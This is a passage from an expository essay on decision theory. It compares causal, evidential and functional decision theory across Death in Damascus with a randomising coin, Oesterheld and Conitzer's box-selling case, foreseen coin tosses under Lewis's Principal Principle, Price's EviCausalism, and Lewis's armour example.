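A₁ = B₁, A₁ = B₂, A₂ = B₁ and A₂ ≠ B₂.

The first three equations imply that A₂ = B₂, which contradicts the last condition. At most three of the four conditions can therefore hold. If the laboratories choose all four combinations equally often, the success rate can't be higher than 75 percent. Quantum mechanics allows a rate of about 85 percent, and experiments have repeatedly violated limits like this one.

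The 75 percent limit depends on the settings being statistically independent of the answers the particles carry. If the source could predict the settings, as Newcomb's predictor predicts choices, it could prepare a suitable pair of particles for every round and always succeed. In this context, physicists call a choice of setting "free" if it is statistically independent of the particles' properties and of anything in the past that influenced them.

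The outcome of an unforeseeable quantum coin like Ben's can be a free choice in this sense, although the coin doesn't deliberate. Ana's carefully considered choice might not be free in this sense if the source had access to a perfect forecast of her decisions. Most Bell experiments therefore use random devices to choose the settings. *Contingent Free Choice* describes this independent kind of free choice and explores what physics might be possible if experimenters had only the weaker kind.

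To trust that a device is unpredictable, experimenters must make assumptions about physics, which the experiment is supposed to test. Bell noted this difficulty and suggested using human choices instead. The BIG Bell Test Collaboration did this on a large scale and reported the results in *Challenging local realism with human choices* (2018). Local realism is roughly the view that particles have properties independently of our measurements and that no influence travels faster than light.

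About 100,000 people played an online game in which the goal was to enter zeros and ones as unpredictably as possible. A program tried to predict each player's next entry from earlier ones, and players scored better when it failed. The experiments also received the entries that the program had predicted correctly. Players produced 97,347,490 binary choices in all. Over 12 hours on 30 November 2016, they supplied more than 1,000 bits per second to 12 laboratories on five continents, which used the bits to choose settings in 13 experiments. The experiments tested photons, single atoms, clouds of atoms and superconducting devices, and the results strongly contradicted local realism.

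People are poor at producing random sequences, and tend to switch between zero and one too often. This doesn't ruin the experiment as long as the patterns in what they type have no connection with the properties of the particles. It also makes no difference whether a player had a reason for typing a zero rather than a one. If events in the distant past determined both the players' keystrokes and the measurement results, the results could still be compatible with local realism. Neither human choosers nor devices can rule this out, since the same events could have determined the output of either. But the experiment does make such an explanation harder to believe, because the correlations would have to run through the thoughts of some 100,000 people.

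## Death in Damascus with a coin that Death cannot predict

A coin that the predictor cannot predict is worth less than $500 to someone facing Newcomb's boxes, even under the rule most favourable to it. Such a coin can be worth far more to someone whose life depends on being where a predictor does not expect her.

Gibbard and Harper's 1978 paper includes a case of this kind, which *Death in Damascus* reproduces. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then says he is coming for the man tomorrow. The man rides to Aleppo, where Death knocks on his door the next day. Death explains that he was surprised to see the man in Damascus because he knew their appointment was in Aleppo. Gibbard and Harper traced a version of the story to Somerset Maugham's play *Sheppey* and thought the story itself was much older.

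They then supposed that the man knows how Death works. Death has an appointment book, whose entries come from highly reliable forecasts made weeks in advance. A person dies if and only if the book correctly states which city he will be in. The man knows that the book lists him for tomorrow, but not which city it names.

Suppose a traveller in this position values survival at 10 and death at 0. Let x be her probability that the book says Damascus. CDT's values are

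U(Damascus) = 10(1 − x)

U(Aleppo) = 10x.

Unlike in Newcomb's problem, CDT's advice here depends on x, the probability that Death has forecast Damascus. The traveller should flee to Aleppo if x is above one half and stay in Damascus if it is below. But x depends on what she expects to do. As she becomes confident that she will stay, x rises towards 1 and Aleppo looks better. The opposite happens as she becomes confident that she will flee, so neither city is a stable choice.

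EDT gives each city a value of about 0, since going to either is strong evidence that Death will be there. EDT has no problem with stability, because its conditional probabilities already account for what she would learn from her choice.

If she stays in Damascus and dies, the counterfactual "she would have lived if she had gone to Aleppo" is true on a causal reading, because the book said Damascus. The same holds with the cities swapped if she goes to Aleppo and dies. But beforehand, a friend who trusts the book should accept both evidential conditionals, "if she stays, she will die" and "if she goes, she will die".

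### Deliberating until nothing changes

One could say that CDT simply gives no advice here. Several causal decision theorists instead treat deliberation as a process that should continue until it reaches a stable point. Brian Skyrms developed the model in 1990, and James Joyce and Frank Arntzenius later used it for cases like this one. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated*, describes four steps:

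1. Calculate the expected utility of each option from your current probabilities.
2. Become more confident that you will take the option that now looks best.
3. Revise your probabilities for the states of the world to fit.
4. Repeat until nothing changes.

Levinstein and Soares consider a version in which the traveller values her life at $1,000, fleeing to Aleppo costs $1, and Death is a perfect predictor. She begins 90 percent confident that she will stay in Damascus. Staying is then worth $100 to her (1,000 × 0.1), and fleeing is worth $899 (1,000 × 0.9 − 1). Because she thinks of herself as rational, learning that Aleppo looks better gives her evidence that she will go there, and so that Death will be there too. She becomes somewhat less confident of staying and calculates again. If she instead became certain of fleeing straight away, Damascus would look better and she would switch back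 to staying.

Let s be her probability of staying. The process stops when the two cities are equally good:

1,000(1 − s) = 1,000s − 1, so s = 0.5005.

Each city is then worth $499.50 by CDT's calculation, although she knows that she will die in whichever one she picks.

Causal decision theorists disagree about what she should do at this point. Joyce says she may go to either city. Arntzenius thinks CDT settles only what she should believe about her choice, and doesn't say which act is rational. William Harper, who co-wrote the original case, held in 1986 that she should go to each city with the probability she has reached, as if she had tossed a slightly biased coin.

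Levinstein and Soares object that Joyce's traveller will sometimes pay $1 to flee to a city where she is sure to die. EDT values staying at $0 and fleeing at −$1, so it recommends that she stay in Damascus and die without paying.

### Paying to be unpredictable

Arif Ahmed added a coin to the story in "Dicing with Death" (2014). In Lu's version, from *On Dicing with Death*, a merchant offers the traveller a fair coin for a small fee, d. If she buys it, she goes to Aleppo on heads and Damascus on tails. Death can foresee whether she will buy the coin, but not how it will land.

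| | Death in Aleppo, heads | Death in Aleppo, tails | Death in Damascus, heads | Death in Damascus, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Stay in Damascus | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Buy the coin | −d | 10 − d | 10 − d | −d |

If she buys the coin, she has an even chance of avoiding Death wherever he is. EDT therefore values the coin at 5 − d and each city at about 0, so it recommends paying any fee d up to nearly 5. The coin can still be the better choice if Death is fallible. If his forecasts are right with probability R when she chooses a city herself, each city is worth 10(1 − R), and the coin is better whenever d is less than 10R − 5. With R = 0.9, she should pay up to 4.

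CDT values the coin at

½ × 10x + ½ × 10(1 − x) − d = 5 − d,

whatever x is. The values of the two cities always add up to 10, so at least one of them is worth 5 or more. CDT therefore never recommends the coin, however small the fee. If the traveller is evenly undecided, each city is worth exactly 5, and the coin offers her the same thing at a price. Ahmed considers it obvious that she should buy the coin, and concludes that CDT is false.

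The undecided traveller's refusal depends on the counterfactual belief that if she went straight to Aleppo, she would have the same chance of surviving as if the coin sent her there. She believes this because she holds the entry in the book fixed while she varies how she chooses a city.

Suppose she buys the coin, it lands heads, and she survives in Aleppo. Death's book must have listed Damascus. She can truly say, in the causal sense, "If I had gone straight to Aleppo, I would have lived and saved the fee." Yet if Death never errs about people who choose for themselves, nobody who goes straight to Aleppo lives. Both claims can be true because the entry was a prediction about someone who would buy the coin. The causal counterfactual keeps that entry fixed but supposes that she is instead a person who goes straight to Aleppo.

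### Whether Death can foresee how she breaks a tie

Schwarz accepts that CDT tells an undecided traveller not to pay, but he argues that we also need to know what happens to someone who remains undecided. In *Dicing with death*, his reply to Ahmed's paper of the same title, he points out that a follower of CDT can't settle on either city. It seems her deliberation can end only when she is evenly divided between the cities and certain not to buy the coin. Something other than deliberation then has to determine which city she goes to.

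This will look to her like a matter of chance, with probabilities that match her indecision. Schwarz quotes Harper's remark that such a person "will have reasoned herself into becoming a chance device". If Death can't foresee how she will break the tie, she may already have what the merchant is selling. Schwarz compares the theories' average payoffs in the four possible combinations.

| What Death can foresee | Following CDT | Following EDT |
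|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor how she breaks the tie | Stay undecided: 5 | Buy the coin: 5 − d |
| Only the coin | Stay undecided: 5 | Go to a city: 0 |
| Only how she breaks the tie | Stay undecided, it seems: 0 | Buy the coin: 5 − d |
| Both | Stay undecided, it seems: 0 | Go to a city: 0 |

CDT does better in the first two combinations, EDT does better in the third, and they do equally well in the fourth. Schwarz concludes that two of the four are counterexamples to EDT rather than CDT.

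An evidential decision theorist could dispute those two. If a traveller can deliberately leave the choice to an unpredictable process in her own head, EDT assigns that option a value of 5 and ranks it above the coin. If she can't do so deliberately, followers of CDT get their 5 only as a side effect of failing to decide.

Ahmed's story requires the third combination, since Death foresees where the agent will go unless she uses the coin. Schwarz argues that CDT doesn't really recommend indecision here. In Skyrms's model, the agent compares each option with the value of remaining as undecided as she currently is. Indecision is usually worth the average of the options, weighted by how likely she is to take each one, but it can be worth less. If being undecided caused her severe pain, for example, she would have a reason to make up her mind.

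In Ahmed's story, she has no stable choice and no stable state of indecision. Being undecided between the cities is worth 0, because Death has foreseen how she will break the tie. While she is undecided, going straight to either city looks worth 5 and buying the coin looks worth 5 − d, so all three options look better than staying undecided. If she settles on a city, she expects Death to be there, so the other city looks better. If she is certain that she will buy the coin, she thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, so going straight to Aleppo is worth 5 and saves the fee.

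Schwarz admits this is awkward but finds it intuitive when the traveller must give up a lot for the coin. Suppose she would lose her arms by buying it. If she is fairly sure she will buy it, going straight to Aleppo gives her a fair chance of surviving with her arms, which seems clearly better than buying the coin. Schwarz suspects that people favour the coin because they can see that neither city is a rational choice and assume that some option must be.

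He considers saying that decision theory has no advice for such cases, or adding a rule for choosing among unstable states. One such rule ranks each state by its value to someone who is in it. Being certain of buying the coin is then worth 5 − d, while being certain of going to a particular city, or undecided between the two, is worth 0. With this rule, CDT recommends the coin after all, even if she must give up her arms for it, as long as losing them is less than half as bad as dying. But the rule evaluates her states of mind partly by the evidence they give about where Death will be, and EDT evaluates acts in the same way.

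### Whether the story makes sense

Lu agrees that CDT rejects the coin, but doubts that the traveller could reasonably believe Ahmed's story. If she ends her deliberation undecided, she doesn't know which city she will go to, and it is unclear how Death could know.

Lu considers two ways Death might predict her choice. Death might fit statistical models to her past behaviour, but she has never faced anything like this before, so her past is a poor guide. Death might instead simulate her thinking, but the simulation would become evenly undecided, just as she does, and Death would learn nothing about how she breaks the tie.

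The second argument assumes that if the traveller can't foresee how she will break the tie, Death can't either. Levinstein and Soares suppose that a traveller can toss a mental coin that Death can predict even though she can detect no pattern in it. A simulation detailed enough to copy whatever process in her brain breaks the tie would give the same result. Lu's argument works if that process is random in the way a quantum device is, but not if it is only hard to predict.

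Lu also argues that even if the story does make sense, people's intuitions about it come from a different situation. In Lu's example, a kicker takes a penalty against a goalkeeper who saves 99 percent of the penalties he faces. The kicker has a gadget that randomises the direction of the kick but leaves a small scar on the kicker's hand. In the first case, the goalkeeper reads the kicker's movements and expression during the kick. The kicker should use the gadget, because it makes the information the goalkeeper relies on useless. In the second case, the goalkeeper makes his prediction when the kicker steps onto the pitch and then closes his eyes. Lu hopes that most people will agree that the gadget would now leave a scar and bring no benefit, and thinks that Ahmed's case is like this second one.

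The second penalty may not persuade anyone who disagrees about Death. If the goalkeeper saves 99 percent of kicks with his eyes closed, players score about half the time with the gadget and once in a hundred attempts without it. Someone who takes such numbers as a reason to use the coin in Damascus will also take them as a reason to use the gadget here.

Lu concedes that followers of CDT will do badly if the story is coherent and they can't randomise for themselves, but says that they were given bad options. Causal decision theorists often give this reply in Newcomb's problem, where people who take both boxes usually start with an empty one. The reply is harder to give here because every traveller has one safe city, one deadly city and the same offer of a coin. Those who buy the coin survive more often, but they didn't start with better options.

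Solomon bases his defence on risk, ignoring the fee and supposing that Death can foresee neither how the coin will land nor that the traveller will use it. If she goes straight to a city, her chance of dying there is already either 1 or 0, depending on what the book says. If she tosses the coin, her chance of dying is 1/2. Before she knows what the book says, tossing the coin is as likely to increase her risk as to reduce it, so Solomon thinks it plausible that she should be indifferent between tossing it and going straight to a city.

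But this balance lasts only while she has no idea which city she would choose. Once she sees herself setting off for Aleppo, she has strong evidence that her chance of dying there is 1, and tossing the coin would halve her chance of dying.

### Choosing the output of a procedure

Levinstein and Soares agree with Ahmed about the coin and use his case to argue for FDT. In their version, going to either city is free, survival is worth $1,000, and the coin costs $1. Under CDT, at least one city is worth $500 or more, and the coin is worth $499.

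If an FDT agent's procedure output "Aleppo" or "Damascus", Death would have forecast that city, and the agent would die there. If it output "buy the coin", Death would have foreseen the purchase but could do no better than chance at guessing where the coin would send her. Buying the coin therefore has an expected value of $499, while choosing either city directly is worth nothing, so she buys the coin.

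FDT thus rejects the counterfactual behind CDT's refusal. Levinstein and Soares say that if someone who bought the coin had gone straight to Aleppo instead, Death would have been there, "at least on a very natural counterfactual".

EDT gives the same advice about the coin, but Levinstein and Soares think it does so for the wrong reason, because it counts every correlation between acts and outcomes. In their blackmail example, a homeowner hears a rumour of termites that would cost her $1,000,000. An accurate and honest predictor sends her a letter demanding $1,000 in just two cases: she has no termites and will pay on receiving the letter, or she has termites and won't pay. Once she receives the letter, paying is strong evidence that she has no termites, so EDT recommends paying. FDT and CDT recommend not paying, because whether she has termites depends on neither her decision procedure nor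 her act.

Lu's question about how Death makes his forecasts also matters to FDT, because FDT's advice depends on how the predictor works. Levinstein and Soares describe a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor looks only at eye colour, because 99 percent of blue-eyed people take both boxes. A blue-eyed FDT agent takes both boxes here, since the forecast does not depend on her reasoning. Likewise, she would have no reason to pay for a coin if Death's forecasts relied only on eye colour.

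FDT also has to make sense of supposing that a fixed procedure gives an output it doesn't give, which may be as impossible as 2 + 2 equaling 5. Levinstein and Soares acknowledge that nobody has a full theory of such suppositions, or of when two procedures are similar enough to count as linked.

"Cheating Death in Damascus" offers another case to show that CDT's trouble doesn't depend on a coin. The traveller can also climb Mount Olympus. Climbing is expensive, but if she dies there she can talk with the gods. Overall, Olympus is worth $500 if Death is there and −$1 if he isn't. Each city is worth nothing if Death is there and $1,000 if he isn't. Wherever Death is, both cities are better than Olympus, so CDT rules out climbing. FDT and EDT recommend it, because Death will have foreseen the climb and she will get $500.

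The outcome here still depends on whether Death can foresee how an undecided person breaks a tie. If he can't, someone evenly divided between the cities has a 50% chance of surviving, which is also worth $500. Levinstein and Soares assume he can, so their follower of CDT gets nothing.

### Two boxes that cost a dollar each

The traveller in Damascus is in serious trouble before she decides anything. For *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) wanted a case where someone could walk away at no cost but loses money by following CDT.

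A seller offers two boxes for $1 each. The buyer may buy at most one. Yesterday, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. Her prediction is right with probability 0.75, and both of them know this. The buyer has no random device whose outcome she can't predict.

| Seller's forecast | Box 1 | Box 2 | Buyer's probability for this forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| He buys neither | $3 | $3 | p₀ |
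| He buys box 1 | Empty | $3 | p₁ |
| He buys box 2 | $3 | Empty | p₂ |

The buyer's probability that box 1 contains money is p₀ + p₂, and his probability that box 2 does is p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is one half or more. CDT therefore values at least one of the boxes at

½ × $3 − $1 = $0.50

or more, and tells him to buy. But whichever box he buys, it contains money only when the seller's prediction was wrong. His average result is

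0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25.

The seller makes an average profit of 25 cents. Under EDT, the buyer should decline to buy, and Oesterheld and Conitzer think the same is true under FDT. Once he has paid, even a follower of CDT agrees that his box is worth only 75 cents, because he now knows which one he chose.

This gives the argument some advantages over Newcomb's problem. Causal decision theorists accuse Newcomb's predictor of rewarding irrationality, but nobody has to do that here. The seller also has a reason to set the situation up, because sellers could make money by looking for followers of CDT if they were common. In Newcomb's problem, nobody has much reason to put a million dollars in a box.

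A causal decision theorist can still point out that when the seller correctly predicts that someone will walk away, both boxes are full, so that person turns down $3 for $1. Walking away is unstable by CDT's standards, because someone who is sure he will do it should expect to gain at least $1.25 by buying a box instead. But nobody can reliably collect this gain by deciding to buy, since the seller predicts buyers as accurately as she predicts people who decline.

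Oesterheld and Conitzer extend the case so that the buyer is certain to lose money. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel the sale for 20 cents. The buyer can't bind himself on Monday to refuse the boxes, and he knows that on Tuesday he will follow CDT, buy a box and lose 25 cents on average. CDT therefore tells him to pay the 20 cents, even though he would lose nothing if he refused both offers.

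Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a *Dutch book*. Defenders of CDT can reply that people often change their plans over time without being irrational. CDT's advice in Newcomb's problem also changes once the predictor has examined the chooser, because she can no longer influence the forecast. Nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday. The buyer changes his view only because CDT treats a choice he is making now differently from one he expects to make later.

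### Buyers who can toss a coin

A coin that the seller cannot predict would protect the buyer if he used it. If he tosses it to choose between the boxes and the seller has filled at least one, he has at least an even chance of finding $3 and gains at least 50 cents on average.

But CDT permits tossing a coin only when the boxes look equally good, and it permits breaking the tie alphabetically too, which a seller could predict. The seller can also try to prevent ties, for instance by always adding a cent to box 1.

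The seller doesn't need to be very accurate either. If she is right with probability ½ + ε, she can put any amount between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε) in the boxes instead of $3. With an accuracy of 55 percent, she might use $2.10. A buyer who follows CDT then expects to gain at least 5 cents from one of the boxes, but buyers lose 5.5 cents on average. To be safe, a buyer would have to be completely unpredictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and won 61 percent more often than it lost.

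A buyer could be a deterministic computer program whose code the seller has read. Some causal decision theorists might say that a true follower of CDT would be unpredictable. That would mean no such program could follow CDT, which Oesterheld and Conitzer find unsatisfactory.

They also consider sellers who penalise randomising. If the seller leaves both boxes empty whenever she predicts a coin toss, as Nozick's predictor does with the opaque box, anyone who tosses a coin and buys a box will lose $1. But this isn't a reliable way to make money from followers of CDT, because a buyer who thinks the seller probably expected him to toss a coin will think both boxes are probably empty, and if he follows CDT he will buy neither.

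The seller does better if she can see him toss the coin and remove the money before he opens a box. Tossing would then *cause* him to lose his dollar, so CDT forbids it. He has to choose a box himself, and the original argument applies. This version shows that a coin doesn't always protect followers of CDT. But it lets the seller act after the choice has begun, so we learn less from it about how much a coin helps against someone who can only predict.

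Randomising makes a similar difference in the Frustrater, a case devised by Jack Spencer and Ian Wells. An envelope holds $40, and two boxes hold $100 between them. If the predictor expected the chooser to take one of the boxes, the other holds the whole $100. If he expected her to take the envelope, each box holds $50. Spencer and Wells think she should take the envelope, although CDT always values at least one box at $50 or more. If she could choose between the boxes with an unforeseeable coin, she would get $50 on average whatever the predictor expected. The envelope is therefore her best option only if she has no such coin, or dislikes risk enough to give up an average of $10 to avoid it.

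### Changing CDT to avoid the loss

Some causal decision theorists require that a choice be stable. This doesn't help the buyer of the boxes if he has no coin, because buying box 1, buying box 2 and walking away are all unstable. If he has a coin and the seller treats randomisers like anyone else, his only stable choice is to buy one box at random, with an even chance of each. If she leaves the boxes empty for anyone she expects to randomise, randomising is unstable too, because someone who knows he will toss the coin would rather not buy.

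Schwarz's suggestion for Damascus would help. If nothing is stable, the buyer could rank states of mind by their value to someone in them. Being certain of buying a box is worth −$0.25 and being certain of walking away is worth $0, so he should walk away. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is stable, so this rule wouldn't apply and CDT would still recommend taking both.

Another proposal is to choose a policy in advance and follow it. A buyer who evaluates whole policies on Monday sees that buying nothing on either day is better than paying 20 cents, so he avoids the certain loss. But choosing a policy in advance makes no difference if the seller offers the boxes once, without an earlier decision. It also makes the right choice depend on irrelevant details. If someone decided whether to eat a peppermint the day before Newcomb's predictor examined her, she might have to follow the policy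 that looked best then and take one box, whereas she would take both if she hadn't faced the earlier decision.

Oesterheld and Conitzer also suggest that the buyer might not have a single probability for what is in each box. He could consider several sets of probabilities, including one where box 1 is probably empty and one where box 2 is, and judge each option by the set that is worst for it. Each box then looks like a bad purchase, so he buys neither. He would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because doing so is better by $1,000 under every set of probabilities. The drawback is that he turns down both boxes at $1 each, although he is certain that at least one contains $3.

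Under the same rule, the traveller in Damascus would buy the coin. If she takes seriously two possibilities, that Death is almost certainly in Damascus and that he is almost certainly in Aleppo, then going to either city is worth about 0 in the worst case, but the coin is worth 5 − d wherever Death is.

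## A fair coin whose landing has been foreseen

The merchant's coin was valuable in Damascus because Death could not foresee how it would land. Now suppose someone can foresee even a genuinely chancy coin toss. You must bet on a single toss of a fair coin. A winning bet pays $100 on heads or $60 on tails, and a losing bet pays nothing. Your bet does not affect how the coin lands. Before you bet, a foreseer who has never been wrong tells you that you will lose if you bet heads and win if you bet tails.

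| What you go by | Value of betting heads | Value of betting tails |
|---|---|---|
| The chances | 0.5 × $100 = $50 | 0.5 × $60 = $30 |
| The foreseer's report | $0 | $60 |

The two can conflict even if the foreseer is imperfect. If r is your probability for tails after hearing the report, heads is worth 100(1 − r) and tails is worth 60r, so tails is better whenever r is above 0.625.

Gallow's *Decision and foreknowledge* defines foreknowledge as knowledge that is caused by the future events it is about. A time traveller who remembers the toss, for example, knows the result in the way that an ordinary witness knows how yesterday's toss came out. So the chance of tails can still be one half even though someone already knows how the coin will land.

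### Evidence that bypasses the chances

In 1980, David Lewis proposed the *Principal Principle*. If you know the chance of an event is x, your credence in it should also be x, unless you have *inadmissible* evidence. Most evidence about a coin toss gives you information about the result only by giving you information about the chances. If you discover that the coin is weighted, for example, you change your credence in heads because you now think its chance is different. Inadmissible evidence, such as the foreseer's report, gives you information about the result in some other way.

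Lewis didn't define admissibility exactly. *The Principal Principle does not imply the Principle of Indifference* (2017) describes his rule of thumb, which was that evidence is admissible if it doesn't override the information provided by the current chances. He counted information solely about the past or present as admissible. Foreseers are an exception, because a foreseer's saying "tails" a minute ago is a past event that also gives information about how the coin will land. Lewis recognised this exception, and the philosopher Ned Hall later called all such sources "crystal balls".

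Suppose you know a coin is fair and also that it will land heads in 99 of the next 100 tosses. Lewis thought it would be an "obvious blunder" to apply the Principal Principle here and give heads a credence of one half. By the same reasoning, you should be almost certain that the foreseen coin will land tails.

### Price's dilemma for Lewis

*Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence* (Price 2011) argues that Lewis's view of supernatural evidence conflicts with his causal decision theory. In Price's version, a winning bet on heads pays $100 and a winning bet on tails pays $50. God truthfully says that the coin is fair. Satan truthfully adds that it lands tails on about 99 percent of the future tosses you bet on, and on about half of the others. Given Satan's information, the expected payoff is $1 for a bet on heads and $49.50 for a bet on tails.

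Price compares a game where betting is compulsory to one where you may decline. Lewis's formula weights each dependency hypothesis by your credence in it, without conditioning on your act. If your bet doesn't influence the coin, the hypotheses can simply be "the coin lands heads" and "the coin lands tails". When you have to bet, Satan's information makes you 99 percent confident of tails, so CDT recommends tails. When you may decline, Satan has told you only how the coin will probably land *if you bet*. Price says that one half is then the only unconditional probability available for tails, so CDT recommends heads.

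This leaves Lewis with three options, and Price finds a problem with each:

- If he recommends heads in both games, he ignores evidence that he said we should use.
- If he recommends tails in both, he uses credences conditional on an act, which CDT forbids.
- If he recommends tails in the first game and heads in the second, his advice about which bet is better depends on whether you may turn down a free bet, which you have no reason to do.

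The argument about the second game is open to question, because you do have another unconditional credence in tails. Return to the $60 prize and the foreseer who is never wrong, and let b be your probability that you will bet. Tails is certain if you bet and has probability one half if you don't, so your overall credence in tails is

b + (1 − b)/2 = (1 + b)/2.

CDT's values are then 50(1 − b) for heads and 30(1 + b) for tails, so tails is better whenever b is above one quarter. Since the bet is free, you should be nearly certain that you will make it. Betting tails is also the only stable choice, because betting would look better if you were sure you would decline, and tails would look better if you were sure you would bet heads. So a causal decision theorist can recommend tails in both games without using conditional credences. The drawback is that CDT's advice depends on what you expect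 to do, as it did in Damascus.

Lewis's official theory is harder to apply. His dependency hypotheses specify only chances here, so the only one is that heads and tails each have a chance of one half whatever you do. You still have to work out what each bet is worth if that hypothesis is true. Betting on heads is worth more if you calculate with the chances, but betting on tails is worth more if you calculate with your credences. Price thinks Lewis has grounds for either calculation.

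Lewis set such cases aside. He wrote in 1981 that he had no firm views about people who think they may foresee chancy results, and found their cases "much more problematic for decision theory than the Newcomb problems". Price replies that Newcomb's problem is extraordinary too, so it is unsatisfactory for a causal decision theorist to answer that problem and decline to answer these.

### A coin that tends to match the choice

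Price also describes a game with the same payoffs as Newcomb's problem. The opaque box will contain $1,000,000 if a fair coin lands tails at midnight and nothing if it lands heads. You may also take $1,000 from a transparent box. Satan says that the coin lands tails for 99 percent of the people who take only the opaque box and heads for 99 percent of those who take both. EDT values taking only the opaque box at $990,000 and taking both at $11,000.

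The causal counterfactuals are different in this game. If you bet tails in the earlier game and win, you would have lost by betting heads, because the coin landed tails. But if you take one box here and the coin lands tails, a causal decision theorist will say you could have had $1,001,000 by taking both. Price expects some causal decision theorists to accept betting tails in the earlier games but insist on taking both boxes in this one.

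That position seems consistent with Lewis's treatment of inadmissible evidence, which concerns what to *believe*. In the betting game where you must bet, Satan tells you how the coin will probably land, and so which bet will probably win. In the game with boxes, he tells you only how the coin's landing is correlated with your choice. You can be 99 percent confident of tails on the supposition that you take one box and still deny that this is a reason to take one box. To show that you should take one box, one also has to argue that choices should follow conditional credences.

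### Changing what counts as a cause

Price's argument for this starts with Hall's proposal that chance is like an expert at assessing evidence. On this view, no evidence is inadmissible. If a crystal ball reliably shows that a coin will land tails, you should conclude that the chance of tails, given that evidence, is high. Lewis agrees with Hall about what your credence in tails should be, but they disagree about what to call the chance.

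Price proposes a similar account of causation, *EviCausalism*. Roughly, a result depends causally on an act if someone who assessed the evidence perfectly while deciding would treat the act as changing the result's probability. On this account, taking one box in the game with boxes makes tails more likely. If you took one box and won, it would be false that you could have had $1,001,000, because the coin would probably have landed heads if you had taken both. CDT and EDT then both recommend taking one box.

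You can reject this definition and still say that your choice doesn't influence the coin. Price thinks you should then allow exceptions to CDT, just as Lewis allows exceptions to the Principal Principle. Price compares a two-boxer to someone who hears Satan's information about the coin but bets on heads anyway, because heads has an equal chance and a larger prize. After losing repeatedly, this person says that the rewards were reserved for irrational people. Price thinks both need to explain why chance or causation should guide choice when the evidence points the other way.

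A two-boxer can answer that the comparison is unfair. By causal standards, the person who bets heads would have won by betting tails, at least if we hold fixed how the coin landed, whereas the two-boxer would have been $1,000 poorer by taking one box. But this answer uses causal counterfactuals to defend a theory based on them, and Price disputes their relevance to choice.

EviCausalism would be absurd if it implied that people could rid themselves of the smoking lesion by not smoking. Price uses a random device to avoid this result. If the device assigned people to smoke or not, those assigned not to smoke would have the lesion just as often as the others, so someone deciding whether to smoke should ignore the correlation between smoking and the lesion. If the device assigned people to take one box or both, the one-boxers would still get rich only if the predictor could foresee what the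 device would select. Price therefore recommends taking one box if the predictor could foresee this, and both boxes if the predictor is a realistic one who works by studying people. He argues that people deciding freely should regard their acts as no more correlated with earlier conditions than if a random device had selected those acts.

Price and Liu (2018), in *“Click!” Bait for Causalists*, turn the same idea into a dilemma that doesn't involve chance. They take an example from the philosopher Michael Dummett, who imagined finding that an envelope never contained a bill if he said "Click!" before opening it, and that he could find no ordinary explanation for this. Price and Liu add a charge of two pence for saying the word. Dummett thought it would be rational to say "Click!", though a causal decision theorist would point out that the letter is already in the envelope.

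In 1954, Dummett called the connection "quasi-causation", because he thought causes couldn't come after their effects. By 1964, he was willing to call such connections backward causation. Price and Liu ask how a causal decision theorist could show that they aren't. If she says that causes must come first, she has to explain why a rule about time should determine which acts are rational. If she says that causes are whatever it is rational to use as means, she must already know whether it is rational to say "Click!" before she can apply CDT.

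### Armour for someone who will survive

Lewis discussed foreseers further in a March 1982 letter to the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz, who published extracts from it with his own reply in *Letters from Long Ago* (2009). Lewis wrote that he believed time travel and precognition were logically possible, and that suitable evidence might convince a perfectly rational person that they occurred. He was unsure how such a person should act, and suspected that the distinction between rational and irrational conduct might break down.

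Lewis's example was a soldier who can spend all he has on armour before a battle. The armour would greatly improve his chance of surviving but leave him a pauper. The soldier then learns from an excellent source of news from the future that he will survive, but not whether he will have bought the armour. Lewis thought there were "excellent reasons both ways". He didn't think the appeal of saving the money came only from the evidential reasoning he rejected in Newcomb's problem.

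Rabinowicz assigned surviving a value of 100 and dying a value of 0, and subtracted 10 for becoming a pauper in either case. The chance of survival is 2/3 with armour and 1/3 without. If the soldier is certain that he will survive, EDT gives buying a value of 90 and not buying a value of 100, so it recommends saving the money. The version of CDT that Howard Sobel developed in the 1970s recommends buying if one weights outcomes by their ordinary chances, because buying then has a value of 2/3 × 100 − 10, or about 56.7, and not buying has a value of about 33.3.

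### Centred chances

Rabinowicz preferred *centred chances*, an idea from Sobel. In a world where you perform an act, the centred chance of a result given that act is 1 if the result occurs and 0 if it doesn't. For example, if you bet on heads and the coin lands tails, the centred chance of winning by betting on heads is 0, although the ordinary chance was one half.

It is harder to define the centred chance given an act you don't perform. Rabinowicz's idea is to start with the ordinary chance and take account of everything that happens independently of whether you perform the act. Suppose you win a bet if two coins match. Someone will toss the first coin whatever you do, and it has a chance of 1/2 of landing heads. The second has a chance of 1/3 of landing heads, but nobody will toss it unless you bet. The ordinary chance of winning is

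1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/2.

You decline, and the first coin lands heads. If you had bet, you would have won only if the second coin had also landed heads, so the centred chance of winning is 1/3.

CDT can use centred chances by calculating an act's utility in each world the chooser considers possible, then averaging these utilities by credence. In ordinary decisions this gives the same answer as using the ordinary chances, because the chooser doesn't know how the coin will land. With a foreseer, the answers can differ. In the original bet, you are certain that the coin will land tails whichever way you bet. Betting on heads is therefore worth $0 and betting on tails $60, so CDT with centred chances gives the same advice as the report.

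The soldier's survival isn't independent of whether he buys armour. Centred chances therefore hold his survival fixed only for the act he actually performs. For the other act, he has to use the ordinary chance. If c is his credence that he will buy the armour, the values are

U(buy) = 90c + 56.7(1 − c)

U(don't buy) = 33.3c + 100(1 − c).

Buying is better when c is above 13/30, or about 0.43.

| How the soldier evaluates the acts | Buy armour | Don't buy |
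|---|---|---|
| EDT | 90 | 100 |
| Ordinary chances | 56.7 | 33.3 |
| Centred chances, certain he will buy | 90 | 33.3 |
| Centred chances, certain he won't buy | 56.7 | 100 |

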